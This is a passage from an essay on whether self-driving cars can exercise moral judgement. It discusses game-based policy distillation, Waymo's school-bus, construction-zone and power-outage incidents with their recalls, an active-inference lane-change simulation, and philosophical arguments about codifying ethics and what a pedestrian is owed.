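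Another 24 adults then played 72 games each against the four distilled policies. With the policy that had learned the three principles, the combined score of person and machine was 43% higher than the average for two humans, and nearly four times the score with the policy distilled from the bare description. People also scored more against this policy than against any other, so its gains did not come at their expense.

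That is a good result, but the principles deserve only part of the credit. The combined score was only 12% higher than with the policy that had been told to put safety first, which means that simple caution already beat human pairs by about 28%. Collisions also dominate the scoring, because a collision gives the pair −250 points and the best possible game gives them 150. Suppose human pairs collide in 10% of games and otherwise average 120 points, for an overall average of 83. Reducing collisions to 2% would raise the average to about 113, a gain of 36%, even if the other games went no better. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

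A keyboard game also does not show how people would act with their bodies at risk. The players could not step back, wave or make eye contact, and no law gave any of them priority. Their pay depended on how their scores ranked, which gave them some reason to want others to do badly. In the second experiment, they did not know that all their opponents were machines. A pedestrian can usually recognise a robotaxi, and may step out more boldly if she expects it to stop, or hesitate if she does not trust it.

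Distillation matters beyond this game because it addresses a problem Waymo reports with its own vision-language model, which is too slow to control a car. A developer could have a large model decide what to do in thousands of street scenes beforehand, then train a small, fast network on those decisions. But the small network would learn the decisions without the instructions behind them. If a city asked for pedestrians to have priority, the developer could change the large model's instructions in a sentence, but would then have to collect new decisions and retrain the small network. It would also copy the large model's mistakes.

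The researchers also trained small networks to imitate the human players, and none did as well as the policy with the three principles. Surprisingly, the network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on bad games too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to recover when coordination broke down. GT Sophy's developers dealt with a similar problem by restarting training from moments just before the agent lost control. A car trained only on recordings of excellent drivers might likewise not learn what to do after a pedestrian misreads it.

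The principle about advantage mattered most when a policy played against a copy of itself. Without it, two identical policies tended to make the same choice, so they did not settle into one going first and the other yielding. Two robotaxis from one company could have this problem at a junction. They need a rule for who goes first, but it could equally be "the car on the right", which does not favour whoever would be hurt least.

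### What each method can mistake for a norm

The four experiments reward different things, so they are open to different proxy errors.

| Method | What training rewards | What it can mistake for a norm |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's penalties | racing fast without penalised contact | fouls that the penalties miss, or keeping away from everyone |
| Ethical risk cost | driving with a low estimated risk | frightening passes that the estimate treats as safe |
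| Ethical Decision Head | actions that raters approve of | the quirks of two raters, or errors in the reward model |
| Tsinghua principles | moves typical of high-scoring games | the weaker party's habit of giving way |

Penalties can teach a policy only about conduct that the developers can detect. A car that creeps towards a pedestrian to hurry her across touches nobody and may add little to her estimated risk, so penalties based on contact or risk could miss it. Preference learning is better suited to this kind of conduct, because people comparing two recordings would notice the creeping at once. But what the policy learns depends on who compares the recordings, and passengers in a hurry might prefer the car that creeps.

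Successful coordination is a useful guide to timing because it shows which movements other people can interpret. But it is a poor guide to fairness, since a smooth encounter would score just as highly on the Tsinghua measures if the pedestrian gave way out of fear as if both sides thought the arrangement fair.

Only Mbrice and colleagues based their training on what people think a car ought to do, and they asked two people. Yang and colleagues had 96 players but inferred their norms from scores. They could have asked each player after each game whether the other had behaved fairly, and checked whether both players thought the high-scoring games were fair.

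GT Sophy's developers had help that carmakers mostly lack. Expert drivers raced against the agent and stewards judged it by standards outside its reward function, so people noticed fouls that its training had not penalized. A car company could recruit pedestrians and cyclists to judge recordings of its cars in the same way. It should keep some of those judgements out of training, because a policy trained on all of them might learn to satisfy the judges without treating people on the street any better.

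## Changed circumstances and the question of moral judgement

Developers train and test a driving policy on situations they have recorded or imagined, but cars keep meeting others, such as a traffic light that has lost power or a lane that a road crew closed overnight. A car can cope with such changes in three ways, and an onlooker often cannot tell which one it used.

The simplest way to handle changed circumstances is switching, in which the car recognises a familiar circumstance and applies a response its developers have already provided, such as leaving a longer gap in the rain. Extension means applying a norm to a case that nobody provided for, as when a car that has learned to yield to pedestrians also yields to someone crawling across the road after a fall. The hardest is recognising an exception, which means seeing that a norm applies but should give way. For example, a car that stays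 still whenever people stand close to it should move if it is blocking an ambulance and the crowd around it is trying to clear a path, because staying still protects nobody in that case.

Moral judgement is the capacity to see which reasons matter in a case, including a new one, and to act on them. It therefore requires extending rules to new cases and making exceptions to them, whereas a car can switch between trained behaviours without moral judgement. If engineers had trained a car to move aside for ambulances in crowds, for example, it would only be switching when it did so. To find out which ability a car lacked, we need to know what its developers had provided for. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA give some of that information.

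### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate Waymo in October 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and drove around it. The following month, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that the company's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. One car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

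Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The features had caused no such trouble before, so the fault came from a new factual error about what the bus was about to do.

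The repair reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. With it, the cars prioritise staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way.

The cars failed to switch from one rule to another, and a fixed ranking of the rules should have been enough to make them do so. Flashing lights and a stop arm are standard signals that drivers must obey by law, and the designers had provided for them. At first sight, the cars seemed to have made an exception where none applied, since someone who understood why buses get priority would see that a bus picking up children doesn't need a clear road. But the cars didn't need that understanding to obey the signals.

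The update was not enough in practice. The school district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet. A delayed update does not explain the later incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by the middle of January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

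At least one repeat incident had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Stopping was correct, but an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo could require a second check before a car accepts an answer that would send it past a school bus, since wrongly passing the bus could kill a child and waiting unnecessarily would delay the car by only a minute.

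Five human-driven vehicles also passed that bus. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet relays a report that the district recorded thousands of such violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo said its repair had made its cars better than people at avoiding these violations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The totals cannot confirm this claim, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met.

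### Closed lanes on the freeway

In spring 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger on another such ride in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

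Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Cones are hard to recognise as a lane closure because each one is a small obstacle beside a gap that a car can easily fit through, and the closure is clear only when they are read together. Misplaced priority is also plausible because a closed lane has no traffic, so a planner that compares the risks from the vehicles it detects could rate it the safest lane on the road. This endangers workers, who may be standing behind a truck where the sensors cannot see them.

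The system here mainly lacked the ability to extend a norm to new cases. Crews arrange signs, cones and lights to suit each site, so developers cannot record every layout. A human driver who knows that roads are closed to protect the people working there can apply the norm to a rope, a row of barrels or a worker holding up a hand.

Waymo filed its recall on 17 June, covering 3,871 cars, according to NHTSA. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in one. This last change is especially useful because the car can slow down before it is certain that it is in a construction zone. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 69 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 12 from 25 mph.

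The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back everyone behind them. A car tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, so even a car that recognised every kind of roadworks could fail to apply the norm. These two incidents led California's DMV to impose a freeway ban on 11 November, which it announced six days later.

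Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incidents, and *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But as with school zones, the average can be good even if the cars drive badly in a few unusual places.

A system that recognises a changed circumstance may still respond badly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could slow down without stopping after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. This is a failure of switching, since the car had the relevant information but did not respond correctly.

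### Dark junctions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the company said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that crossing is safe, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

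CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections and adds that the mobile network failure cut cars off from staff. Mayor Daniel Lurie told Waymo's chief executive that one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to messages reproduced in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

About 70 people were on duty to help Waymo's entire fleet. If each request took one of them a minute and 80 requests arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, a new request would have 200 others ahead of it and would wait nearly three minutes. These rates are invented, but the wait grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

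Asking for confirmation before crossing is a sensible rule for one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out. When hundreds of cars follow it at once, they block the junctions that the rule was supposed to make safer. The cars therefore lacked the ability to recognise an exception. A taxi driver told by his employer to phone before crossing such a junction would stop trying once the line had been busy for a while, and would at least move out of the way of a fire engine.

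No single car could detect that hundreds of others were also waiting. Waymo's staff could see the backlog, so they were better placed than any car to recognise the exception. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to fix if the operator treats each car as independent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage. That is a fair explanation for the traffic lights, but Waymo itself set the confirmation rule.

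The repair gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This should work in the next power cut, but it could be the wrong response after an earthquake, when the lights may also be out and people may be standing in the road because they are afraid to go indoors. Philip Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

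Experts disagree about whether the cars needed more human help or less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup staff in a catastrophe. William Riggs blames regulators for requiring a constant connection, and says the cars could have pulled over without one. More staff would have shortened the queue but could not have helped a car with no signal. Every car therefore needs a safe way to act when no one answers, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop, crossing it and parking on the other side.

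Waymo's engineers repaired each fault largely by adding a response or a ranking for the circumstance that had caused it. They recognised the exception or extended the norm themselves, then gave the cars another case in which to switch. This protects people when the same circumstance recurs, but only after it has already put someone at risk.

Lack of time was not the main obstacle either. The cars were standing still at the school bus and the dark junctions, and roadworks usually have signs well before the cones. A model too slow to steer could have taken several seconds to decide what to do. Developers could therefore try to build moral judgement into a slower component, if a machine can have moral judgement.

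### A siren and a full lane line

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car that breaks one traffic rule to obey another. The car is in the left lane when an ambulance may be approaching. It should move right to let the ambulance pass, but a solid line forbids changing lanes, and other drivers will honk if it crosses.

The model has four positions: a start, a decision point, the crossing and the right-hand lane. The simulated car has a mild preference for reaching the right-hand lane normally and a much stronger one in an emergency. It also has a strong aversion to honking. The model uses active inference, which gives each plan a single score based on how far its expected outcomes are from the preferred ones and how uncertain it would leave the car about its situation. The car is more likely to choose plans with lower scores.

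The car has to infer whether there is an emergency. It starts with a probability of 12.5%. A siren sounds 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise, so by Bayes' rule the probability after hearing one is

P = (0.125 × 0.875) / (0.125 × 0.875 + 0.875 × 0.125) = 0.5

If the situation stays the same and the siren sounds again, the probability of an emergency, P, rises to 87.5%. This can reverse the decision. For example, if the right-hand lane is worth 1 point normally and 8 in an emergency, and honking subtracts 4, crossing is worth 1 + 7P − 4 points. That is positive once P exceeds 43%, so a single siren is enough. These values are invented, and the calculation leaves out uncertainty.

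Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions of ten steps each.

| Lane line | Siren | What the simulated car does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Stays in its lane |
| Full | Throughout | Crosses despite the honking |
| Dashed | None | Crosses |
| Dashed | Throughout | Crosses, with growing confidence |
| Full, then dashed | None | Waits for the dashed line, then crosses |
| Full, then dashed | Throughout | Crosses the full line quickly, despite the honking |
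| Full, then dashed | Starts after three steps | Crosses in a similar way but stays unsure for longer |

The simulation shows that context-dependent preferences can make one norm override another, in a model small enough for an outsider to read. The model also retains some uncertainty about whether there is an emergency, so the car can still change its plan.

The example does not show that the car can recognise an exception. Constant and colleagues chose the preferences by hand to illustrate the method, and they state that the model is built for one task and does not learn from experience. The model already included the siren and the response to it, so the car is only switching to a behaviour specified in advance. A harder test would put a cyclist in the right-hand lane. The model has no way to represent her, so the car would steer into her just as it would into an empty lane.

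This car also obeys the lane rule only because of the honking. If nobody honked, its mild preference for the right-hand lane would be enough to make it cross a solid line without any emergency. People who understand the rule have a reason to obey it even on a quiet road, since the line may mark a place where changing lanes is dangerous.

Waymo's trouble with school buses also shows how a ranking of norms can be harmless for years and then produce bad conduct because a software update changes the car's estimate of the facts. The researchers set the true context themselves in the simulation and gave the car fairly reliable cues to it, but working out the context is often the hardest part on a real street.

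Constant and colleagues suggest that a coloured light on the roof could show other drivers how confident a car is in its plan. This might help at a junction where several cars arrive together. But a pedestrian could easily think the light meant that the car had detected her, when it only meant that the car was confident in its plan.

### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Some philosophers think no improvement of this kind could give a machine moral judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments for this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about autonomous weapons, but much of their reasoning would also apply to cars. The first argument runs roughly as follows:

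1. Nobody can capture moral judgement in a set of rules that a person without moral understanding could apply correctly in every case.
2. A computer can only follow rules.
3. So a computer cannot exercise moral judgement.

Moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, supports the first premise. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, argues that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason for it, or even a reason against it, in another. If a bus is trying to pull out, that is a reason for a driver to make room for it. But if a child is crossing in front of the bus, the same fact may give the driver no reason to move at all. Particularists say that any rule, and any list of exceptions to it, will meet a case like this.

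Opponents reply that better principles can still hold in such cases. W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people, which always count even when another duty outweighs them. On his view, we need judgement to weigh them against each other, so even someone who rejects particularism may accept the first premise.

A learned policy poses a problem for the second premise. In one sense, such a policy follows rules, because a computer carries out its arithmetic step by step. But the first premise is about moral rules that a person could state and apply, and a network with 600,000 parameters is not a set of such rules. It may respond correctly to cases that no one could sum up in a principle. John McDowell, whose work inspired much of the case against codifying morality, thought that people acquire moral perception through upbringing rather than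 from rules. Learning from examples is at least a little like upbringing. So even if morality cannot be codified, the argument does not prove that machines cannot judge well.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that training reintroduces codification. Somebody has to choose the reward function or the people whose judgements count, and a flaw in that choice will shape the policy, as happened when GT Sophy's penalties missed some shoves. A policy also has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, and if particularism is right, a single new fact can change which resemblances matter.

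Suppose a situation has 20 features, each present or absent. If each feature's weight never changes, a system needs to learn only 20 weights. If any feature can change the significance of any combination of the others, the system has to learn 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations separately. Real morality is probably somewhere in between, since an injury is nearly always a reason against doing something. But the system will have the fewest examples of the rare combinations, where judgement matters most.

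The argument about codification therefore gives us a reason to expect mistakes in unusual circumstances. This is a weaker conclusion than Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted, but it is still a reason to limit where the machines operate.

Brad Hooker objects that people who judged without general principles would be hard to trust, because others could not predict what they would do. Pedestrians depend on predicting what cars will do, so it seems better for a car to follow a few clear norms nearly all the time and to make exceptions only when the reason is obvious to the people around it, such as an ambulance behind it.

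The second argument is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare such a machine to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is motivated by racial hatred. Something is wrong with sending him to war even if he never breaks a rule. To act for a moral reason, they argue, an agent needs attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action, and machines have neither. They present this as a reason against using such machines, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

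The comparison is less persuasive for cars. The soldier acts for a terrible reason, whereas a car without attitudes has no reason of its own, and people don't feel insulted when a lift door reopens without caring about their hand. We also distrust the soldier partly because his hatred makes him likely to do something worse when nobody is watching. A car can also fail in new circumstances, but we can object that it is unreliable without judging its motives. The argument is strongest for machines designed to kill, where the victim may be entitled to have a person make the decision to kill her.

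### Degrees of moral agency

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on a range from mere tools to full moral agents, according to how independently they act and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof catch has what they call operational morality, because its designers built their values into it and it assesses nothing itself. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to some moral features of a situation itself. Engineers may never build a machine with the full moral agency of adult humans.

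On this scale, a car that stops for a bus because of a fixed rule is close to operational morality, and a planner that weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's has some functional morality. The scale is useful because engineers can improve a car's moral sensitivity without settling what a mind is. Wallach and Allen also recommend combining explicit principles with learning from experience, which fits what Waymo has had to do.

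A single scale can mislead, though, because a car that detects more facts and ranks more norms is better at switching between them but may be no better at recognising exceptions. The San Francisco cars handled thousands of dark junctions correctly but could not determine when to stop requesting help. A buyer or regulator told that a car has "functional morality" may expect it to cope with situations nobody has prepared it for.

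Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think developers should not build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine the reasons developers and philosophers give, including that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public would trust them, and that they might reason about morality better than people. They find none of these reasons convincing. Preventing harm, for example, is an ordinary aim of safety engineering, and a machine can be safe without being a moral agent. They call for a halt to selling such machines until their makers have better reasons.

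Their argument works well for school buses. Waymo needed a correct ranking, accurate predictions and careful remote staff, and calling any of these moral agency would add nothing. It might even do harm, because a company that calls its car a moral agent makes it easier to blame the car.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument for keeping machines out of roles that call for moral decisions is less helpful on an ordinary street, because a car cannot pass a cyclist without dividing risk between her and its passenger. A person cannot take over that decision in the last second, and on 12 January a person who had time to answer got it wrong. Wallach and Allen are right that the car has to be sensitive to such facts, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are also right that this sensitivity does not entitle it to decide which norms to set aside. A company can accept both points by training a car to detect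 the cyclist and setting public limits on what it may do to her.

### What a pedestrian is owed

When a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk and a self-driving car stops for her, she might be owed a car that understands why it should stop, or only one that reliably acts as it would if it understood.

The best case for reliability starts from what we may demand of strangers. Kant distinguished duties that others may force us to fulfil from duties that also concern our motives. A driver who stops only because he fears a fine has given the pedestrian all she can demand of him as a driver, although we may think less of him. If she can't demand good motives from a person, it's hard to see why she could demand them from a car. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The people who drove past the school bus on 12 January presumably understood why children need protection. If a machine without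 understanding would hit fewer pedestrians than those drivers would, rejecting it because it lacks understanding would sacrifice someone's life for a quality she could never observe.

The best argument for understanding is that this kind of reliability may be impossible without it. Engineers can establish how a car behaves only in the kinds of situation they have tested. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and they must start the count again for each new kind of situation. Testing a car on rows of cones, for example, doesn't establish how it will handle a traffic break. Someone who understands why a road is closed can handle both, because the reason is the same even though the two look nothing alike. On this view, a machine that always did what understanding requires, even in unforeseen cases, would have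 to grasp the reasons in some form.

A self-driving car that stops because a pedestrian's outline matches a pattern does not recognise her as someone whose life matters. She may feel that she is depending on a mechanism that happens to work today. A human driver who nearly hits her can see what he did, apologise and drive differently in future, and those responses are part of treating her as a person.

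The argument from unforeseen cases is the stronger of the two, but it does not prove that the understanding has to be inside the car. She needs the car to keep behaving safely when circumstances change. If it cannot extend a norm to a new case, it can slow down when it is unsure, as Waymo's cars are now supposed to do in possible construction zones. People can supply recognition and apology if someone at the company understands what the car can do and answers for it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. She therefore seems to be owed reliable conduct from the car and understanding from the people who send it out.

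Those people therefore have a demanding duty to recognise the exceptions that their cars cannot. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. It had an argument, since some of its passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. But it could have offered a narrower change, such as routing its cars away from streets where buses were picking up children. By January, the violations had continued after the repair, and Waymo's managers had good reason to see that they should limit normal service.
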